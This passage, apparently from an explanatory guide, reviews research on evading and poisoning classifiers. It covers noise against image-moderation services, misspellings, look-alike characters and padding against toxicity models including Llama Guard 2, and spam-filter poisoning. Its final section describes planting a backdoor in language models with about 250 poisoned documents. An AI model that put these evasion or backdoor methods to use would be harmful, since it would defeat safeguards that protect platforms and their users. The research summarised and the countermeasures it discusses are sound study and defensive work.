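OpenAI's service flagged 912 of the unaltered images, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985, and only those images counted in each service's results. Including the rest would have credited the noise with images that the service already let through. The restriction matters even more in a second collection, UnsafeBench, where OpenAI's service flagged only 704 of 3,010 unaltered images. Counting every unflagged image as a success would have produced a success rate of about 77% even for a change that had no effect. The researchers relied on each service's own first decision rather than the collections'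 labels because such labels contain errors and don't always match a provider's rules.

Any classifier will fail if noise destroys the picture. Without a limit on damage, Gaussian noise eventually removed the flag from all the images that OpenAI's service had flagged, and speckle noise did so for 99.6% of them. The researchers therefore set a minimum structural similarity to the original (identical pictures score 1). For each image, they kept the noisiest version they had tested that still met this minimum. At a minimum of 0.6, speckle removed the flag from 45.5% of the images Amazon's service had flagged (438 of 962), 31.7% of Google's and 30.4% of OpenAI's.

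The services differed more on inverted colours. Amazon's service dropped 44.0% of its flags, compared with 6.3% for Google's and 8.1% for OpenAI's. Greyscale and swapped colour channels each changed fewer than 5% of the decisions at every service. The comparison is not exact, because the services report their results in different forms. The researchers counted an image as flagged by Amazon if it received any moderation label, but as flagged by Google only if Google rated a category at least "likely".

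Results also varied with the kind of material, though the researchers tested this only on OpenAI's service. Inverting the colours removed 34.7% of the flags in UnsafeBench, about four times the rate for the pornographic images. Within UnsafeBench, images of self-harm lost their flags most often, followed by sexual images, and violent images generally lost theirs least often. One possible reason is that explicit pornography scores far above the threshold while more ambiguous material only just exceeds it, but the researchers don't report how the scores were distributed.

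A third collection, Hateful Memes, is harder to interpret. Inverting the colours removed 21.5% of its flags, which Alecci and colleagues treat as a sign that the service is weak at understanding pictures and text together. But according to the documentation they cite, the service checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and checks for hate only in text. They submitted each meme as a single image, so the flags were presumably for one of those three image categories. The lack of a hate check on images may also be why the service flagged only 11.5% of the unaltered memes.

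The success rate counts only images that were flagged at first and passed after noise was added. It leaves out images that passed at first and were flagged afterwards, so it doesn't measure how often noise backfires. This matters to someone whose holiday photographs would have passed unaltered.

The audit also tested classifiers in isolation, not whole platforms. A platform that buys one of these services can also look at an account's history, check an image more than once or send doubtful cases to human reviewers. The comparison between services rests on a single collection of pornographic images, so it is weak evidence about the photographs a protector is likely to have, such as a marble statue that a nudity filter wrongly flags. Such a picture may be closer to the threshold and need less noise, which the audit did not test.

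### Why visible noise works

These results are compatible with the √*d* factor, which compares the total sizes of two changes. If the computed perturbation has a total L2 size of *r*, random noise needs a total size of about √*d* × *r*. Noise that changes each of *d* values by a typical amount *s* has a total size of *s*√*d*, so *s* must be about equal to *r*. Random noise therefore has to change each value by roughly as much as the computed perturbation changes the whole picture.

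In the linear example, the photograph that scores 0.93 is at an L2 distance of 0.39 from the 0.9 threshold. A computed change of that total size moves each pixel by 0.0039, or one step on the 256-step brightness scale. Random noise that typically moves each pixel by 0.39, more than a third of the range from black to white, gets the photograph below the threshold only about one time in six (ignoring the pixels that can't become any darker or brighter). Noise that strong is obvious, but a person can often still tell what the picture shows.

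Strong speckle noise replaces pixels, which erases some of the fine detail the classifier relies on and adds a texture of its own. Its effects therefore don't average out to zero as they do in the linear example. When Hosseini and colleagues added speckle to a photograph of a gazelle, Google's service returned "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower", which suggests that it treated the speckle as foliage. If a flag depends on finding particular details, removing them will lower the score more often than raise it.

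Random noise is generated without a surrogate model, so a mismatch between a surrogate and the operator's model can't weaken it. But the simple alterations that Alecci and colleagues tested in 2023, including random noise, were not very effective in absolute terms. The most effective one, covering part of the picture with a black square, also changed the picture most.

The protector therefore has to accept visible damage. That may be tolerable for a snapshot whose subject matters more than its quality, but less so for a portfolio or a profile picture. Obvious noise also gives a human reviewer a reason to look more closely.

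### Can the operator remove it or train against it?

Speckle is easy to remove because isolated black or white pixels stand out from their neighbours. Hosseini and colleagues applied a filter that replaces these pixels with a weighted average of the surrounding ones, and used a smoothing filter for Gaussian noise. In all their tests on photographs and faces, Google's service then returned mostly the same results as for the originals. For example, it again identified the gazelle correctly, with 91% confidence. An operator could add such a filter without retraining the classifier. The 2026 audit didn't test filtering, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would survive.

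Training on noisy pictures also helps, but mainly against the kind of noise used in training. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) found that networks trained on one distortion could outperform people on it and still do very badly on others. Training on speckle, for instance, didn't prepare a network for uniform white noise.

Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet photographs. Training with Gaussian noise raised a network's accuracy on pictures with that noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy on pictures with artificial fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. When the noisy pictures had also gone through JPEG compression, which changed them in ways people could hardly see, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. An operator who trains on noise therefore also has to reproduce what happens to a file before it reaches the classifier.

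Newer models have less need for special training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the huge collections of web images used to train recent models contain noise, blur and compression damage. As a result, many models now do about equally well on the standard test of such distortions. Li and colleagues therefore designed six stranger distortions, such as breaking a picture into bent vertical lines or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. Most models did much worse on these, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on which omni-moderation is built, also had difficulty.

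People also had difficulty with the distorted pictures. Geirhos had found human vision more robust than the networks of 2018 on nearly all of twelve distortions, and a protector who uses visible noise depends on that advantage. Li and colleagues showed their pictures to 19 people, who saw each one for 2.5 seconds and then chose among 16 categories. The best models matched or outperformed the best of these observers. Friends looking at a photograph have more time and usually know what to expect, so they may recognise more than the experiment suggests. But if an operator uses one of the best models, noise strong enough to mislead it may also make the picture unrecognisable to its intended viewers.

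## How are text classifiers misled, and how do they recover?

Thousands of pixels in a photograph can each become one brightness step lighter or darker without anyone noticing. But the smallest change to a text swaps, adds or removes a whole character, and readers can usually see it.

The limit d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε from the first section therefore needs another measure of difference. Counting altered characters is easy but unreliable, because a single letter separates "now" from "not", while "tomorow" still reads as "tomorrow". The protector needs the intended readers to understand the message, and the only sure way to test that is to ask people. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) did this in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, using a program to misspell and pad 200 comments, half of them toxic. Ten people rated how toxic the comments were, and nobody saw both the original and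 altered versions of the same comment. The original got the higher rating only 14% of the time, and the difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

Gradients are still of some use. The model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be changed by tiny amounts. A program can follow the gradient to adjust these numbers, as projected gradient descent does with pixels, and then pick the real words whose embeddings are closest to the result. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) altered texts this way in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. In one of their examples, a classifier passed a sentence about absurdities in the immigration system of "the USA" but flagged it as toxic when "USA" became "us". Most people who disguise their words don't have the white-box access this method needs, so they rely on the way software processes spelling.

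### What a tokenizer does to a misspelt word

Before a model can score a text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Older tokenizers split at spaces and punctuation and replace any word outside the vocabulary with a marker for "unknown". Most current tokenizers keep common words whole and break rare words into smaller pieces.

Suppose someone misspells "marathon" as "marahton" so that an advertiser won't classify them as a likely buyer of running shoes. The tokenizer may have a single token for "marathon" but split "marahton" into "mar", "ah" and "ton", depending on its vocabulary. A person still reads the word as "marathon", but the model receives three pieces that appeared mostly in other words during training, none of which it has learned to associate with marathons.

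Suppose a linear classifier starts from −1, adds 2 for "marathon" and 0.8 for "training", and ignores unknown words. A message with both words has a sum of 1.8, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.86. Misspelling "marathon" as "marahton" lowers the sum to −0.2 and the score to 0.45. If the advertiser's threshold is 0.5, swapping those two letters is enough to change the classification. A neural network can recover some of the meaning from the surrounding words, but misspellings can still mislead it. Kurita and colleagues trace this sensitivity in BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, to its tokenizer.

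Unknown words can influence a classifier's decision, because it can learn to associate the "unknown" marker with a particular class. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) describes a hate-speech classifier that seemed unusually good at not flagging merely offensive tweets because it had a small vocabulary. On average, it failed to recognise over 40% of the words in each of those tweets, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. If a classifier associated unknown words with hate speech instead, misspelling words would make it more likely to flag a text.

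### The main kinds of change

Spelling changes include swapped, dropped or repeated letters, stray punctuation, and digits in place of letters. Adding or removing spaces has a similar effect, because it changes where the tokenizer splits the text into words.

Look-alike characters are harder for a reader to spot. The Greek letter omicron looks like a Latin "o" in most fonts, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, treats them as different letters. If an omicron replaces the "o" in "marathon", the word looks the same to a reader, but the tokenizer receives a string that may be new to it. Some characters take up no visible space, and placing one inside a word can also break it up. These two tricks are the closest text equivalent of the faint noise used on photographs. They are also easy for software to detect, because people rarely have an innocent reason to put a Greek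 letter in the middle of an English word. Google's *improving text classification* (2023) lists both, along with keyword stuffing, among the tricks that Google's classifiers have to withstand.

A spell checker can't reverse a word substitution, such as "long race" for "marathon", because it contains no spelling error. Only a model that has learned the connection between the two terms will recognise the substitution. The more obscure the substitute, the fewer readers will understand it.

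The protector can also leave the revealing words alone and add harmless ones, as spammers do in email. In the linear example, twenty extra words with a weight of −0.1 each would lower the sum by 2, as much as the misspelling did. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that this exploits a mismatch between the classifier and the category. A hateful remark makes a text hateful however many ordinary words surround it, but a classifier that adds up evidence from all the words lets the ordinary ones offset the remark.

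Whether misspelling or padding works better depends on the model and on how much text the protector adds. Kurita and colleagues found that misspellings and look-alike characters cut BERT's recall on toxic Wikipedia comments from 91.4% to 60.8%, while repeating harmless phrases from the same comment cut it only to 88.2%. Padding only dilutes the evidence that misspelling removes. Gröndahl and colleagues got much larger effects from padding when they added 10 to 50 words, often more than the original tweet contained.

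### The early tests, and the end of Perspective

Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is the classifier that researchers have tested most publicly. Publishers and researchers use it to score how toxic a comment is, from 0 to 1. On 24 February 2017, shortly after its demonstration page launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered nine of the page's sample phrases by hand, mostly by doubling a letter or putting a dot inside a word (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). The scores fell from between 0.79 and 0.91 to between 0.02 and 0.20. An alteration that worked on a word in one phrase was also likely to work on that word in another.

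The same test exposed false positives. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 0.89, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 0.83. Perspective evidently responded to individual words, which explains why damaging one word was so effective.

A year later, Gröndahl and colleagues retested the altered phrases and got scores between 0.38 and 0.94, so Google had improved the model. Removing the spaces between words and adding "love" at the end still brought all nine below 0.40, the upper limit of Perspective's "unlikely to be considered toxic" label.

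Their larger experiment covered seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. The table gives F1 scores for two of them, a classifier that reads whole words and one that counts short sequences of characters. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The first section's example, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, would have an F1 score of about 0.62.

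| Change to the text | Word-based | Word-based, retrained | Character-based | Character-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Swapped letters | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Digits for letters | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Spaces added | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

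"Retrained" means that texts altered in the same way were added to the training data. The two classifiers learned from different collections, so comparing rows is safer than comparing columns. Even so, the character-based classifier never failed completely, and after retraining it handled every change reasonably well. Removing the spaces turns a whole comment into one unknown word for the word-based classifier. Retraining can't fix that, because exactly the same string will rarely appear again.

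These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, two of the 2017 phrases, with their altered spelling, scored 0.88 and 0.86 on Perspective, slightly more than the unaltered versions had scored five years earlier. Perspective still runs as of October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, citing lower demand for a standalone tool, and nobody will be able to repeat the tests after that.

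### Spellings and codes that people invent

The 2022 scores come from *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023), which tests how classifiers cope with misspellings that people really use. A classifier may have learned to handle published examples like those from 2017, but not new ones. Ye, Le and Lee took their spellings from social media, where people alter words to avoid a filter, to add emphasis, as in "brooooooo", or to make a pun, as in "democRATs".

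The spellings came from social media users, but the researchers inserted them into existing toxic comments. In each comment, they replaced one word that strongly influenced a BERT classifier. Crowd workers then judged whether each result looked like something a person would write, and 1,339 comments passed. The workers rejected more than 30% of the alterations that dropped letters or replaced them with symbols, probably because the missing letters made the original word harder to recognise. Puns had the highest acceptance rate, at 88.8%.

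At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the comments in normal spelling and 67.2% in altered spelling. BERT caught 55.7% of the altered comments. RoBERTa, a related model, caught the most in normal spelling, 91.5%, but no more than BERT in altered spelling. Altering a single word therefore reduced Perspective's detections by about one-sixth, a much smaller drop than in 2017. But Ye and colleagues deliberately changed an influential word, and someone who doesn't know which words most affect the classifier may evade it less often.

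Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can disguise a censored word by replacing it with characters that sound the same but mean something else. Chaya Hiruncharoenvate, Zhiyuan Lin and Eric Gilbert tested this on the microblogging service Weibo in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015). Their program chose among possible substitutes partly at random, so censors couldn't stop it by adding one word to a blocklist. Because the substitutes consist of ordinary characters, blocking them would also catch innocent posts. The rewritten posts stayed up longer than the censored originals had, and most native speakers could work out what they meant.

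That experiment tested a system that relied heavily on keyword lists. A trained model that uses the surrounding words, or represents how characters sound, is more likely to recognise a homophone. The false positives would still be a problem for the operator, though a smaller one if the model uses context well.

TikTok users have developed a shared vocabulary that includes "unalive" for "kill" and "le$bian" for "lesbian". Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed creators about it for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators used such words to avoid restrictions they considered unjustified, while trying to keep their videos easy for their intended audience to find. They had to guess how the platform's software would react. Interviews can show why people adopt a code, but not whether the code kept a video from being taken down.

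A code also becomes less useful as it spreads. If thousands of people write "unalive", the operator has thousands of examples to learn its meaning from. The homophone program partly avoids this problem by varying its substitutes, but a community needs everyone to use the same word.

### Cleaning up the text before scoring it

The operator can try to undo the changes before the text reaches the classifier. Unicode normalisation converts variants of a character into a standard form. For example, it turns the extra-wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones. It does not turn a Greek omicron into a Latin "o", because they are different letters, so the operator also needs a table of look-alikes. Removing invisible characters is simple in English, but some of them affect how words are written in Persian and several Indian scripts, and many emoji depend on them. Deleting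 them everywhere will therefore damage ordinary text.

Spell checkers can repair many other changes. Gröndahl and colleagues found that a standard one raised the score of the word-based classifier in the table from 0.40 to 0.67 on texts with swapped letters, close to its original 0.70. The spellings in NoisyHate were harder to repair, and the four spell checkers that Ye and colleagues tried restored between 58.3% and 75.5% of the words. All four did well on mixed capitals, which mostly just need to be converted to lower case. That conversion also removes the insult in "democRATs" by turning it into "democrats".

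The spell checkers differed most on words in which symbols or digits replaced letters. Google's search suggestions restored only 32.2% of these words, compared with 80.9% for pyspellchecker, a simple program that looks for the most likely word within a few edits. Ye and colleagues suggest that pyspellchecker did well overall because it always returns its most likely correction, while the others leave a word unchanged when their confidence is low. They tested only words that needed correcting. On a real platform, a program that always returns a correction would also change surnames, slang and foreign words, and Hosseini and colleagues had already warned that spell checking could increase false positives.

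### Models that read characters

Another option is to represent words so that a misspelling makes little difference. Google's RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this without a vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 ones and zeros. A small neural network then compresses these into 256 numbers, which the classifier uses in place of a token's embedding.

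The network learned from words in 157 languages and from copies of those words with random typos in up to a quarter of their characters. Training rewarded it for placing two versions of the same word close together and different words far apart. "Marahton" should therefore end up near "marathon", even if that typo never occurred in training.

Bursztein and colleagues report that classifiers using RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than those using other methods when 20% of the words contained typos, and over 10% less susceptible to deliberate changes to characters. They were also about one percentage point more accurate on clean text, averaged over four datasets and three types of model, so here the operator gains robustness without losing accuracy on normal spelling.

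Google has also used RETVec in Gmail. Google says that replacing the spam classifier's previous text representation with RETVec improved the detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the use of its specialised processors by 83%. These are relative changes, and Google gives no starting values. If the classifier now catches 38% more spam, it can't have caught more than 72% before, so the figure presumably describes only one part of Gmail's spam filtering. It also covers all spam, disguised or not, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from resistance to altered spelling.

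RETVec is trained only to handle variations in spelling. It treats a correctly spelt euphemism as an ordinary word, and it does not specifically protect a classifier against added text. As more operators adopt similar representations, people trying to protect their text from classifiers have more reason to replace words instead of misspelling them.

### Training on altered text

Kurita and colleagues also tested retraining when the operator knows what the changes look like, using newer models than those in the table and a mixture of misspellings, look-alikes and padding. BERT's recall on toxic Wikipedia comments fell from 91.4% to 60.4%, and training on comments with the same kinds of noise raised it to 76.5%. On a smaller collection of tweets, recall fell from 72.1% to 34.2% and recovered only to 44.6%.

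Performance on unaltered Wikipedia comments fell slightly, with recall down about one percentage point and the F1 score down from 0.685 to 0.653. But the researchers used the same program, with the same list of toxic words, to alter both the training and the test comments. A real operator has to guess which words people will disguise and how, so these figures are probably close to the best case.

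They also built a model that learns to restore disturbed words from their characters and context. It needs context because some disguises are real words, such as "duck", which may stand in for a swear word or mean a bird. Without special training, this model caught 64.2% of the toxic comments with altered spelling, compared with BERT's 60.8%, but BERT did better on padding. When both models were trained on noise, averaging their predictions raised recall on the mixture to 79.9%.

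### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for a way to repair the classifiers without retraining them. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, components that determine how much each token's representation draws on the other tokens. They set the output of each head to zero, one head at a time, and measured how the classifier's errors on altered texts changed. If the errors decreased, the head had contributed to the failure.

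On a collection of human-written comments, one attention head mattered far more than the rest. The altered texts in this test had all already misled the classifier, so its accuracy on them started near zero. Switching off that head raised accuracy on these texts by 50.5 percentage points for BERT and 70.4 for RoBERTa. Switching off two heads lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by only 0.2 and 0.6 points, respectively.

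That drop in accuracy was small because only 7.9% of the comments in the unaltered test set were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been right 92.1% of the time. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga used a set in which half the comments were toxic, switching off the two heads lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for BERT and 19.5 for RoBERTa. These heads evidently help to recognise toxic text, and without them the classifier flags fewer comments.

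The gains shrank almost linearly as the proportion of toxic comments increased. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 87.1 points when 10% of the altered comments were toxic, but by only 9.9 when 90% were. Extending the line to a set of only toxic comments gives a gain of about zero. BERT's figures follow the same pattern. Nearly all of the recovery must therefore have come from harmless comments that the classifier had flagged because of the alterations. This repair would do very little against someone who disguises a post to avoid a flag, and it might even help them by making the classifier flag less.

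Results differed on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, where training on altered examples worked better overall than switching off two heads. Training raised accuracy on altered texts to 45.3% for BERT and 58.9% for RoBERTa without reducing accuracy on unaltered texts. With two heads switched off, both models reached just under 30% on altered texts. Switching off the heads still gained 15.5 points for BERT and 38.4 for RoBERTa when 90% of the altered texts were toxic, and accuracy on a balanced set of unaltered texts fell by less than one point.

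Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Meta built for moderation. With full access to the model, they misled it on 80.5% of the ToxiGen statements they tried. Toxic statements altered to mislead BERT also misled Llama Guard 2 in 42% of cases, and those altered to mislead RoBERTa did so in 31%, so a protector with only a surrogate model would have a much lower chance of success. In August 2026, Jian, Cui and colleagues reported in *EvoHarmBench* that leading commercial language models still missed most disguised violations in Chinese text, even though the meaning remained recognisable.

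## Can junk data spoil what a classifier learns?

Unlike misspelt words and added phrases, poisoning changes what a classifier learns. How this works is easiest to see in older spam filters, because they learn by counting words.

### One word, counted by hand

Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 good messages and 1,000 spam messages. The word "allotment" appears in 10 of the good messages and in no spam. The filter gives each word a score between 0 (innocent) and 1 (typical of spam):

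score = *p*ₛ / (*p*ₛ + *p*ₕ)

Here *p*ₛ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *p*ₕ is the share of good messages that do. For "allotment", the score is 0 / (0 + 0.01) = 0.

Now someone sends 200 junk messages that contain "allotment", and the filter learns them as spam. The word appears in 200 of 1,200 spam messages, or 16.7%, and its score rises to 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.01), or about 0.94.

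One word rarely decides how a message is classified, because a simple Bayesian filter multiplies the odds that each word implies. A poisoned word with a score of 0.94 implies odds of about 17 to 1 in favour of spam, and a word with a score of 0.1 implies odds of 1 to 9. If the filter starts from even odds, a message containing both words gets a score of about 0.65. Adding a second poisoned word raises the score to about 0.97. If a gardening club's newsletter contains several such words, the filter will start to send it to the junk folder.

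The first few junk messages have the most effect. Ten raise "allotment" to about 0.5, a hundred raise it to 0.90, and the second hundred add only 0.04. Common words are much harder to spoil. A word that appears in half of all good messages would reach only 0.25 after the same 200 junk messages.

Junk that the filter learns as spam causes false positives, and junk that it learns as good mail causes false negatives. For example, a word that appears in 100 of the 1,000 spam messages and in no good mail has a score of 1. If the filter learns 200 messages with this word as good mail, the score drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.167), or about 0.38. A protector who wants their own posts to pass usually needs false negatives, which are harder to arrange because somebody has to label a message that looks like spam as harmless.

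### What the early tests measured

In the early 2000s, people used "Bayesian poisoning" for almost any attempt to confuse a filter with extra words. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions about it matched their commercial interests. Two companies that sold non-Bayesian filters claimed that it worked, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter claimed that it had little effect.

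His own tests from 2004, on a filter called POPFile, tested evasion and did not involve the filter's training data. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, each message contained a web bug, a remote image that shows the sender when someone has opened the message. He used this feedback to train a second filter, much as a protector might train a surrogate model. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had found a small set of words that would get a spam message past that user's filter. This method fails if the user turns off remote images.

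For the 2006 article, Graham-Cumming did corrupt the training data. His filter retrained itself on every message, using its own verdict as the label. He sent it junk messages with the header (the sender and routing information) of a real spam message, which ensured the filter would classify them as spam. The body was a single invented word of eight letters. These messages increase the total amount of spam, so every genuine spam word appears in a smaller share of it. In the formula above, a word that appears in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 1 of 1,000 good ones has a score of 0.99. After 100,000 junk messages without that word, its score is about 0.5.

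The effect on the whole filter was much smaller. With 100 junk messages for every real spam message, or 341,700 in all, the share of spam the filter caught fell from 99.80% to about 97%. The filter let through 101 of 3,417 spam messages, which took more than 3,000 junk messages for each one. It also became slightly better at recognising good mail. An operator could defeat the method by deleting rarely seen words from the database, or by stopping the filter from training on its own verdicts.

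Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried to cause false positives instead. Using a collection of 2,412 good messages and 481 spam messages, they added about 100 words to each spam message, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. The filter's precision fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, and the share of good mail it wrongly blocked rose from roughly 4% to 10%. Recall rose slightly, to 100%, so the filter now caught every spam message.

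That gives every spammer a reason to leave the poisoning to the others. Stern and colleagues compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a sender who stops adding the words gets more mail delivered than the rest. They also expected poisoning to work slowly on existing filters, which had already learned from plenty of clean mail, and to do more harm to a new filter that had seen only poisoned spam.

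### A dictionary in every message

Four years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did far more damage with fewer messages. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter that uses the formula above with one addition. It pulls the score of a rarely seen word towards a default value:

*f* = (*s* · *x* + *N* · *P*) / (*s* + *N*)

*P* is the word's score from the first formula, *N* is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is the default, and *s* is the weight given to the default. As *N* grows, *f* approaches *P*.

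The researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and assumed that the filter would learn their junk as spam. Each junk message contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. With 101 such messages, 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of the good mail. So few were enough because each one raises the scores of tens of thousands of words at once. Under the formula, a word that appears in 10 of 5,000 good messages and in no spam goes from a score of 0 to about 0.91 once 101 junk messages contain it. A standard English dictionary was less effective because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail.

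The 1% figure counts messages, so it understates the amount of junk. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of the messages, the junk contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on the number of different words in a message would catch this version of the attack. The sender could then spread the dictionary over many shorter messages, but would need a larger share of the mailbox.

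Junk data can also be used to block one particular message. A dishonest contractor, for example, might want to block a competitor's bid. The junk then needs only words that are likely to appear in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. In one test, with 300 junk messages against a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is approximate.

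Removing harmful items before a classifier learns from them is a form of data sanitisation. The method that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each candidate message:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test messages.
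4. Repeat this with five random draws, and discard the candidate if the average damage is large.

Training on any dictionary message reduced the filter's correct decisions about good mail by at least 6.8 on average, while training on ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the dictionary messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. It couldn't detect the junk aimed at a single bid, because that junk does no harm until the bid arrives. The method also depends on one message having a noticeable effect on a tiny training set. In a neural network trained on millions of examples, a single item would have almost no effect, and retraining the network for each candidate would take a great deal of computation.

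Another countermeasure moved the filter's thresholds after training, on the reasoning that poisoning raises the scores of both good mail and spam. This kept good mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when junk made up only 1% of the training messages.

### False reports from users

All this junk was labelled as spam in the training data. Large mail services also learn from their users, who can move a message out of the junk folder or press a "not spam" button. Someone who controls enough accounts can therefore label junk as legitimate mail.

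In a June 2010 lawsuit, Microsoft accused a spammer of giving Hotmail's spam filter misleading feedback. The company alleged that Boris Mizhen and others had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* puts the alleged volume at up to 200,000 messages a day. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of Mizhen had cited this feedback as proof that the messages weren't spam, since so many users had apparently wanted them.

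Gmail had the same problem. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", with at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. He also recommends two checks before a new classifier replaces the old one. The operator should run both on the same traffic and look for large differences, and the new one should correctly classify a fixed, carefully checked set of examples. Bursztein doesn't report how far the campaigns shifted the filter, or how much these measures helped.

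Mike Hearn, who worked on Gmail's abuse team for about four and a half years, describes in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014) how Gmail calculated a reputation between 0 and 100 for each sending domain, and later for other features of a message, such as its links. User reports counted for much more than the filter's own verdicts, so the filter could correct its mistakes, but false reports could also influence it. Accounts had to be free because the service needed many users, and spammers could sign up for as many as they liked. Gmail made accounts more expensive to obtain in bulk by detecting automated sign-ups and requiring phone verification from suspicious users. The black-market price rose from about $25 to about $100 per thousand accounts. Above that price, spammers could profit by buying SIM cards and using up the phone numbers.

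A cap on reports and a higher price for accounts reinforce each other. If a provider counted at most ten reports a day from each account, the 200,000 daily moves in the Microsoft case would require 20,000 accounts, which would cost $500 at the old Gmail price and $2,000 at the new one. A spam business could afford to buy these accounts once, but probably not to keep replacing them if the provider kept closing them.

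Spammers can avoid the sign-up controls by stealing accounts that already have a normal history. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found bots using stolen accounts to vote "not spam", which let the spammers' machines keep sending for longer. Their method, which grouped accounts by behaviour, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

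These measures are a serious obstacle for a protector. One person's false reports now carry almost no weight among those of millions of users. Reports from a few thousand people who agree to mark each other's posts as harmless might carry some weight, but they could look much like a spam campaign, and the operator has good reason to discard both kinds of report.

### Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number of items?

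A larger training set protects the operator if poisoning requires a certain share of bad examples, but not if a fixed number is enough. Someone who needs 1% of the messages has to supply about 100 in a set of 10,000, but ten million in a set of a billion.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (a fixed string of characters) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise,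 a type of hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared the model's perplexity on its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is hard for the model to predict, as gibberish is. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful backdoor. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

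The number of poisoned items also mattered most in two other sets of experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poison making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned finished chat models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

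These results don't mean that 250 junk posts could ruin a moderation classifier. The spam filter's formulas help explain why. If an invented word occurs nowhere in good mail, its *P* is 1 as soon as one spam message contains it. Its smoothed score *f* then depends only on *N*, the number of junk messages. If *s* is 1 and *x* is 0.5, ten junk messages give the word a score of 0.95, whether the mailbox holds a thousand messages or a billion. But "allotment" occurs in 1% of good mail, so the number of junk messages needed to raise its score grows with the mailbox. Reaching 0.94 takes 200 junk messages when there are a thousand good messages and a thousand spam messages, and 200,000 when there are a million of each.

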